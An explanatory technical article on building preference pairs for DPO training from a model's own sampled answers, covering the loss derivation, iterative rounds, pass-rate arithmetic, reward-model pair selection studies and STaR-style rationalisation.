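# Building preference pairs from a model's failed answers: correction, repeated sampling, compute cost and distance from the reference model

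## What is a preference pair, and what does training on one do to a model?

Preference optimisation adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response that the model should become more likely to produce, and a rejected response that it should become less likely to produce. In the early work, human raters decided which response was better. On tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, the model being trained can write both responses, and its failed attempts become the rejected ones.

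Most of this work uses the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO has since become a common stage in building open models. Two such model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, go through supervised fine-tuning (training to reproduce example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OLMo 3's DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

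### Sampling and scoring responses

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 200-token solution in which every token had probability 0.8 would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Because these products are so small, practitioners work with the natural logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and is about −44.6 in this example. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy.

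Sampling means drawing each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. A temperature setting controls how often the model draws less likely tokens. On a moderately difficult maths problem, some responses will be right and others wrong. The model's pass rate on that problem is the share of responses that a checker accepts.

One of the two kinds of checker is a verifier, a program or model that marks a response right or wrong. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, writes it as a function that returns 0 or 1. In mathematics, a verifier usually compares the final answer with a known one. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and did not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess scored the same as a sound derivation.

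A reward model is a neural network, usually trained on human comparisons, that gives a response a numerical score. It can grade responses to prompts that have no known answer, but its scores contain errors. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) restricts reinforcement learning to prompts with a programmatic check, to avoid a reward model whose noise might dominate the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a reward model for open-ended quality, where no deterministic check exists, but leaves out prompts with complicated instructions because the reward model could not grade them reliably.

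### Reward, minus a price for moving

DPO starts from an objective that earlier methods pursued by reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, r the reward and π the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model, normally taken just before preference training begins. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the first term as the expected reward of the trained policy and the second as its deviation from the reference. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the objective penalizes that deviation.

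The measure of deviation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Because the average is over the new policy's responses, the divergence increases a lot when the policy concentrates on responses that were very rare under the reference, and comparatively little when it drops a few responses that used to be common.

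Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from such text can get high scores that don't reflect the quality of its answers. Without the penalty, the policy may also produce only a small variety of high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, and the route to it is short. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward term can then go inside the logarithm, as a factor exp(r/β) multiplying the reference probability. After division by a constant Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one, that product is itself a probability distribution. What remains is the KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when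 its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the reward is a verifier's 0 or 1. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by e, about 2.7, before rescaling. The optimal policy then solves the problem 40% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the success rate rises to 99.98%, at 1.61 nats. In both cases, the relative probabilities of the correct responses don't change. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

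### From comparisons to a loss

The formula is no use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The older pipeline therefore fitted a reward model to human comparisons and then ran a separate reinforcement-learning step against it. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around instead, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

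They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It holds that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r\,|\,x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give each response an even chance, and a lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Only probabilities that a computer can evaluate are left. Choosing the policy π_θ (θ stands for the model's parameters) that makes the observed labels most likely gives the DPO loss for a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r:

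$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

This takes four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under the policy and one for each under the reference. The reference never changes during a training run, so its two can be computed in a single pass over the data before training. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this halves peak memory.

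The Bradley–Terry step is an assumption about how the labels are generated, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that practitioners often have no way to check it. The assumption is false when the labels come from a verifier, because a correct answer then beats an incorrect one every time, which under the model would require an infinite difference in reward. The loss on such a pair therefore stays above zero at any finite reward gap.

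### What one update does

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) acts as a reward that the policy itself defines. Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward, written r̂. The gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,w\,(g_c-g_r),\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)$$

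Here g_c is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability under the policy, and g_r is that of the rejected response. Training steps go against the gradient of the loss, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's. The factor w is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, moves towards 1 if the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks towards 0 once the policy separates the two responses well, so the pairs that the implicit rewards still misrank have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving the weight out could make the model degenerate. β scales the whole step and also appears in both implicit rewards, where a smaller value makes the weight shrink more slowly as the gap in log-probability grows.

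Before training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2 = 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1, the value that Pang and colleagues settled on for their grade-school maths experiment, and training raises the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowers the rejected one's by 3. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, multiplying by β gives 0.5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

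| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | β × gap | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

The row with −1 and −6 has the same loss as the worked example, even though the chosen response has become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap. The chosen response often becomes less likely in real training runs too, a pattern known as likelihood displacement. When β is 0.1, a gap of 5 has only a modest effect on the loss. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would require a gap of about 22.5, which means multiplying the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by roughly six billion.

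Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that in an idealised setting a gradient step does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair, however good the response is. Pan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, state the same result. It holds only roughly for a real network, which uses the same parameters for all its responses. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on one pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, but a response close in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. Still, DPO seems to have no direct way to make a good solution more likely if it isn't in the data.

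### Rounds of training on the model's own attempts

Data is on-policy when the model in training generated it without outside help, and off-policy when it came from another source, such as a different model or a person. The original DPO recipe sampled both responses from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues expected people to often reuse public datasets instead. In that case, they recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the model and the data.

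The importance of on-policy data is unsettled. Lambert recounts that work around Tülu 3 in 2024 suggested that at least some responses need to come from the model being trained. The later OLMo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams instead took chosen responses from a large Qwen 3 model and rejected ones from a very small one, on the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than their origin. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning, which scores fresh samples throughout training, tends to slightly outperform DPO in controlled comparisons. *Rufus-Air* uses reinforcement learning for that stage of its recipe so that the reward acts on the policy's own samples rather than on a fixed dataset.

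Iterative DPO is a compromise between fixed and continually refreshed data. The data stays fixed within a round, but the latest model generates new data before the next one. In Pang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with about 7,500 for training, the current model, at first Llama-2-70B-Chat, generates 30 solutions to each problem. Answer matching sorts them into right and wrong, and a script steps through both groups together to form 10 pairs per problem, about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in all. Training starts from the current model, with a frozen copy of it as the reference. In the next round, the newly trained model generates the solutions and serves as the reference.

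Accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three. A single round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so repeating the cycle helped more than enlarging the dataset. The gains came partly from a term that Pang and colleagues added to the DPO loss, which directly raises the chosen response's log-probability. Without it, the first round reached only 61.8%.

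Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, ran the same kind of cycle for four rounds, with 40,000 questions per round and again with β = 0.1. They also replaced the reference with the newly trained model after each round, so the loss in round four compares the policy with the model produced by round three, not with the model from before round one.

Every round needs at least one right and one wrong response to a prompt, and the model often gives no right response to a hard prompt. If its pass rate on a problem is 5%, two independent samples will both be wrong 90% of the time, and sixteen will all be wrong 44% of the time. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rao and colleagues got an average of 5,246 usable pairs from their 40,000 questions when they drew two samples per question, and 16,241 when they drew sixteen. Some of the questions that gave no pair were too easy, with no wrong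 sample to reject, and the rest had no right sample to choose.

Pang and colleagues handled such prompts in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they dropped the prompts, which removes the problems the model most needs to learn. On GSM8K, they added the human-written solution to the pool of correct responses so that it was never empty. This requires a human-written solution for each such prompt, and the added text is off-policy.

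One way to get a chosen response from the model itself is to keep sampling until the verifier accepts one, which takes more samples on average as the pass rate falls. Rao and colleagues instead correct a failure. They show the model its own failed attempt and the known answer, then ask for a new step-by-step solution. If the new solution passes their checks, they use it as the chosen response and a failed attempt as the rejected one.

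## How are pairs picked from many samples, and do more samples help?

Building pairs from a model's own responses requires choosing the number N of responses to draw per prompt and a rule for which two to keep. The rule depends on the checker. A verifier marks each sample right or wrong, and any right one can serve as the chosen response against any wrong one. A reward model ranks the samples, and the usual rule pairs the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. Raising N with a verifier adds prompts that would otherwise give no pair, whereas with a reward model nearly every prompt already gives a pair, so the extra samples only change which responses go into it.

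### Pairs from a verifier

A preference pair for a maths problem comes from sampling N solutions and keeping one that passes the verifier as the chosen response and one that fails as the rejected response. Rao and colleagues used this method as their baseline, sampling at temperature 1.0 and picking the failed solution at random. It is a form of best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, but the verifier gives only scores of 0 or 1, so all passing solutions tie for best. A problem yields no pair if its N solutions are all right or all wrong.

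The chance that a problem stays in follows from its pass rate p. If the samples are independent, all N are right with probability p^N, and all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. These two outcomes exclude each other, so the chance of getting at least one of each kind is

$$P(\text{usable pair})=1-p^N-(1-p)^N$$

If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that N independent samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer, and so give a pair, is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.1, this chance rises from 18% with two samples to about 81% with sixteen. At p = 0.01, it rises from 2% to 15%.

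| Pass rate | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a problem the model solves 90% of the time is as likely to produce a pair as one it solves 10% of the time.

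With N = 8 samples per problem, the dataset already includes almost all the problems that the model solves about half the time. A larger budget mainly adds problems on which the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Suppose a collection has 1,000 problems at each of the pass rates 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Two samples per problem give about 700 pairs, 16 give about 1,960, and 64 give about 2,470. The hardest group's share of the pairs rises from 3% to 8% and then 19%, while the number of samples needed per pair rises from about 9 to 24 and then 78. Rao and colleagues argue that solutions marked correct are most likely to be verifier mistakes when they took many attempts to find, and that the policy has to move further from its reference to learn them.

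The counts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct show the same slowing. The average number of pairs rose from 5,246 at N = 2 to 9,692 at N = 4 and 13,224 at N = 8, but only to 16,241 at N = 16. If all 40,000 questions had the same pass rate, the count at N = 2 would imply a rate of about 7% (or 93%), and sixteen samples would have given about 27,600 pairs. The shortfall suggests that pass rates vary a lot, and that many are so close to 0 or 1 that sixteen samples don't include both a right and a wrong solution. The extra pairs did not raise the model's scores on maths tests.

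Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, derived the same formula for reinforcement learning. The widely used algorithm GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt whose samples all get the same reward. They also worked out how many samples it takes, on average, to see both outcomes. After the first draw, the wait for a failure averages 1/(1 − p) draws if the first was a success, and the wait for a success averages 1/p if it was a failure. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

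$$\mathbb{E}[\text{draws}]=\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}-1$$

Getting at least one correct and one incorrect answer takes an average of 3 samples when the pass rate p is 0.5, about 10 when it is 0.1 and about 100 when it is 0.01. For a 90% chance of seeing both outcomes at p = 0.01, it takes about 229 samples. Li and colleagues drew 256 samples for each of 1,000 maths problems from a Qwen maths model and concluded that a typical budget of 8 covers only problems with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9. *DRIFT* (2026), another reinforcement learning paper, uses a stricter range of 0.2 to 0.8, within which at least 83.2% of groups of 8 samples contain both outcomes.

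Some methods respond to this arithmetic by varying the number of samples per prompt. Li and colleagues moved samples from problems where the model had little left to learn to harder ones, giving some of them 93 samples. This raised average scores on maths benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, and they estimate that a uniform budget would have needed about twice the compute to do as well. *SERA* (2026) ranks prompts by the same formula and gives no samples to those unlikely to produce a mixed group. The formula applies unchanged to DPO, since a DPO pair also needs a success and a failure on the same prompt, but these gains come from reinforcement learning and might not carry over.

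### Pairs from a reward model

Before the field settled on taking the highest and lowest scores, some researchers tried to choose pairs in ways that relied less on the extremes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argued that preference pairs should ideally come from the optimal policy of the DPO objective, which nobody can sample directly. Statistical rejection sampling gets around this by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with probability

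$$\exp\!\big((r-r_{\max})/\beta\big)$$

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. At β = 0.5, their usual setting, a response whose reward is 1 below the maximum has a 14% chance of acceptance. As β approaches zero, only the best response survives, which is ordinary best-of-N sampling. A larger β accepts more of the middling responses and so puts less trust in the reward model.

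In their experiments, a 770-million-parameter model wrote 64 candidates per prompt, the algorithm kept 8, and a reward model labelled pairs drawn from those 8. Both human and automatic raters preferred the model trained on these pairs to one trained with DPO directly on existing human preference data.

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, simplified the procedure. They drew 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and kept every one of the 120 possible pairs whose reward gap exceeded a threshold. On two chat benchmarks, this did better than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Pairing the highest with a random response did worse still, and on one benchmark the model scored lower than it had before this training. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a random choice sometimes rejects a good response. Their method also trained on more pairs than the alternatives,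 so its lead may come partly from the amount of data. One recent descendant, *Ada-RS* (2026), uses rejection sampling over candidate pairs to teach a model when a question needs extended reasoning.

Pairing the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one nonetheless became the usual rule, typically with five samples per prompt. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) still builds its pairs this way and cites earlier work in which five samples were enough for significant gains.

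### From 5 samples to 400

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this rule with a much larger budget. They used four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 were base models, which they first fine-tuned on chat data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 already followed instructions. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, at temperature 0.8, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. The researchers set β to 0.1 when training Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.01 for the other three models.

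Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a version of GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

When each pair combined the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved slightly before declining. The fine-tuned Llama base model fluctuated without a clear gain, and the fine-tuned Mistral base model tended to get worse. More sampling raised the reward model's scores for the best responses, but the trained models did not benefit.

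To find out which end of the ranking was causing the problem, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They kept the lowest-scoring response, the highest-scoring one, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These seven positions allow 21 pairings, with the higher-reward response as the chosen one. They built a dataset from each pairing and trained all four models on each dataset, producing 84 trained models.

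The best results came from choosing the answer with the maximum reward, or one at μ + 2σ, and rejecting one at μ − 2σ. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.2% with pairs of μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ. The model learned much less from pairs whose rewards were close together, and reached only 34.6% with μ + 2σ and μ + σ. None of the 84 models was worse than the one it started from.

They repeated 11 of the pairings with 400 samples per prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These were the length-controlled win rates:

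| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

When the maximum is the chosen response, using μ − 2σ instead of the minimum as the rejected response raises the win rate by 7 points. Moving the rejected response from μ − 2σ to the average lowers the win rate by only about 1 point, and the drop becomes steep only above the mean. Xiao and colleagues call μ − 2σ the crucial position, but these figures support avoiding the minimum more strongly than they support a precise optimum at two standard deviations below the mean. Pan and colleagues also found no steady trend when they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the quality of the rejected response.

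Xiao and colleagues also tried positions further below the mean, using 200 samples. Rejecting the response closest to μ − 3σ gave 44.1% and μ − 4σ gave 43.6%, little different from the minimum's 43.1%. These may not be independent of the minimum result. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 is on average 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ will often be the minimum itself. However, *BEACON* (2025), a paper on deciding when to stop sampling, reports that rewards sometimes have extreme low outliers, in which case the minimum can be much further down.

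### Why the lowest score makes a poor rejected response

Xiao and colleagues tracked the training loss on six datasets, all with the maximum as the chosen response. The loss was lowest when the rejected response was the minimum, but models trained on those pairs did worse on the benchmark than models trained with the rejected response at μ − 2σ. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. When the rejected response was at μ + 2σ, the loss barely fell, apparently because the model could not tell the two responses apart.

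They also argue from theory that, for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the gap between the highest and lowest of n samples grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n). Calculated exactly, the average gap is 2.3σ for 5 samples and about 5.9σ for 400. When the reward gap is large enough, the logistic function in the loss saturates and the pair contributes almost no gradient.

This argument is missing a step, because the gap in the DPO loss is between the policy's implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores. Every pair therefore starts with the same weight, however far apart its scores are, and its weight falls only as the policy learns to separate the two responses. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) also argues for better rejected responses, but it includes the condition that a large quality gap makes a pair less informative when the implicit rewards reflect that gap. The loss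 curves are at least consistent with policies separating the extreme pairs most easily.

The rarity of the rejected response may also matter. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies below μ − 2σ, so a response there represents a kind of failure that the model produces fairly regularly. The lowest-scoring of 400 samples could be a very unusual failure, and making it less likely would then do little for the model's ordinary answers. Xiao and colleagues did not test this directly, and their results don't separate the effect of rarity from that of an oversized reward gap.

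### The lowest of five

Estimating μ − 2σ takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues proposed a simpler rule. The rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five random samples, and the chosen response is the highest-scoring of all n. As n grows, the chosen response keeps getting better while the rejected one stays about as bad. At n = 5, the rule is identical to the conventional one.

They call the lowest of five an effective proxy for μ − 2σ. The proxy is loose, since the lowest of five normally distributed rewards averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The difference probably matters little, because the results change little between μ − 2σ and μ.

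Under this rule, all four models improved as n went from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores rose and then levelled off.

Finally, Xiao and colleagues compare their 400-sample result with five-sample baselines that Meng and colleagues published in 2024. Those baselines include SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. Arena-Hard is a second benchmark in which a judge compares answers with those of GPT-4. All models in the table started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

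| Training method and pairs | Samples | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, highest against lowest (published) | 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| DPO, highest against lowest (Xiao and colleagues' rerun) | 5 | 45.2 | 47.9 | – |
| DPO, highest against lowest (Xiao and colleagues) | 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| DPO, their improved selection | 400 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |
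| SimPO, highest against lowest (published) | 5 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| SimPO, highest against lowest (Xiao and colleagues) | 400 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 34.8 |

The scores for the improved selection match those of the maximum paired with μ − 2σ at 400 samples, so that row seems to use the original selection and not the lowest of five.

With 80 times as many samples, Xiao and colleagues beat the published DPO baseline by 0.9 points of length-controlled win rate, 2.7 points of raw win rate and 2.1 points on Arena-Hard. The 0.9-point gain could easily be noise, because a win rate near 50% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The length-controlled gain over their own five-sample rerun is 3.9 points. The rerun is the fairer comparison because it uses the same code and settings, but it scores 3 points below the published figure for what should be the same method, so differences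 between implementations are about as large as the effect of the extra sampling. The AlpacaEval win rates may also be inflated because Xiao and colleagues used that benchmark to find the best pairing, which makes Arena-Hard the more independent check.

The first few samples helped far more than later ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 23.8% to 31.9% with pairs from two samples, and to 45.2% with pairs from five. Gains on other abilities were small. On GSM8K, the model scored 75.1% before this training, 76.9% after training with five samples and 77.3% with 200. None of those pairs came from a verifier, so the result is only weak evidence of how scaling N would affect training on maths problems with checkable answers.

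### Other studies of the sampling budget

Other recent work mostly uses fewer samples and broadly supports the view that going from two samples to five or ten helps more than going much higher. *DreamBoothDPO* (2025), which applies DPO to image generators, finds a substantially smaller gain from 4 images per prompt than from 10. The paper attributes this to the number of possible pairs, which grows quadratically, from 6 to 45, while the compute needed to generate images grows only linearly. Kim and colleagues found that training on the best of 8 samples converged faster than training on the best of 2, but they tested this in a synthetic linear model with 32 parameters, which is weak evidence about language models.

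*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) is the most direct attempt to explain how to choose N, the number of samples. It studies reward models trained on best-of-N pairs and finds that increasing N has two opposing effects. The first is that the gap between a good response and a worse one becomes easier to learn. In the simplest version of the paper's setting, where the rejected response is an independent random draw, each additional sample increases the gap in learned reward between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59.

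A larger N also makes the comparisons less varied. The chosen response is almost always near the top of the quality range, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. If the rejected response is the worst of N, then as N grows, every pair approaches the same comparison, the best possible response against the worst possible. This fits the decline Xiao and colleagues saw and the recovery once they rejected less extreme responses. The connection is still an analogy, because Pukdee and colleagues studied only the reward model and did not train a policy on their pairs.

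In their synthetic experiment, the best N fell as the dataset grew. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. The effect was weaker with real responses to UltraFeedback prompts, where a smaller N never overtook a larger one. However, 8,192 pairs at N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs at N = 16 and needed half as many generated responses. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce, for example because people have to supply them, and a small N with more pairs when labels are easy to get, as they are from a verifier or reward model.

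*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, reaches a similar conclusion about fixed compute budgets. If every response takes the same compute, then under its bound it is better to use more prompts than to sample more responses per prompt. Additional responses become worthwhile when processing the prompt takes a lot of compute, because the model can reuse that work for each new response. Even then, the best number of responses per prompt grows only as the two-thirds power of the ratio of the compute needed to process a prompt to the compute needed to write a response.

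More prompts don't always help either. In the *Olmo 3* technical report (2025), DPO performance does not rise steadily with the amount of preference data, and the models' developers tune the dataset size. *DreamBoothDPO* cut its prompts from 4,000 to 1,000 by training in two steps instead of one.

*BEACON* varies the number of samples from prompt to prompt. It samples responses one at a time, updates its estimate of the reward distribution after each, and stops when the expected improvement from another sample is too small to justify the compute. In an iterative DPO experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it roughly matched the MATH500 test accuracy of a fixed 16 samples per prompt over seven rounds, while using fewer samples on average. The number it needed also fell as training went on. The paper describes the experiment as preliminary.

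Choosing pairs better can sometimes substitute for drawing more samples. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, kept the usual five samples per prompt but picked the pair with the largest reward gap relative to how much the two texts differed. Pairs chosen this way have a somewhat smaller reward gap but fewer irrelevant differences, and the method improved on pairing the highest-reward sample with the lowest.

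However, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from one method of selecting pairs. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the current model generates new candidates throughout training. Some runs used random pairs, which a judge model then labelled. Others concentrated on prompts where the model was most uncertain and on pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Selecting pairs this way gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per update. It did help Gemma-2B, the most fragile of the models, avoid occasional collapses in general ability. They tested only this selection method, on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following data, not on mathematics or code.

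## How is a failed attempt turned into a chosen response?

When a model gets a problem wrong on every attempt, there is no good sample to select. One workaround is to show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called this rationalisation, and most later methods for repairing failures start from it.

### Reasoning towards a known answer

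STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is a training loop that Zelikman and colleagues tried on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model first attempts every problem, and a script keeps the solutions with the right final answer. For each problem it got wrong, the model then gets the problem again with a hint that shows the answer, such as the word "CORRECT" beside one of the options, and writes new reasoning. If that reasoning ends in the right answer, it joins the training data with the hint removed. The loop then fine-tunes the original model on everything kept and starts again. STaR is older than DPO and has no rejected responses, so it discards the failed attempts.

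Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, it made little difference, raising accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%, and it supplied solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems. GPT-J could rarely work through a word problem to the correct answer, even when the prompt included that answer.

In theory, showing the answer is a shortcut to something that sampling could do anyway. Write x for the problem, r for the reasoning and a for the correct answer. By Bayes' rule,

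$$p(r\,|\,x,a)=\frac{p(r\,|\,x)\;p(a\,|\,x,r)}{p(a\,|\,x)}$$

Sampling the model repeatedly and keeping only the solutions that end in a produces exactly this distribution. At a pass rate of 1%, that takes 100 samples on average for each solution kept, while a model that conditioned perfectly on the answer would need one. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to prove that reasoning conditioned on the answer is, on average, at least as likely to lead to the right answer as reasoning drawn without it. For example, suppose a tenth of a model's approaches reach the answer 95% of the time and the rest reach it 5% of the time. An approach picked without the answer succeeds 14% of the time. Conditioning on the answer raises the share of good approaches from 10% to 68%, and the success rate to 66%.

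Real models don't carry out this calculation. When a prompt contains the answer, they produce text that plausibly follows the prompt, and that text may justify the answer without deriving it. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from a version of STaR that included hints during training. The question was where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model reasoned that people wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was the train station, the hinted option.

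A check on the final answer does not catch such reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left rationalisation out of a similar training loop because, in preliminary experiments, it substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning. Sampling at higher temperatures, which Zelikman and colleagues tried as an alternative to rationalisation, also produced more right answers from bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

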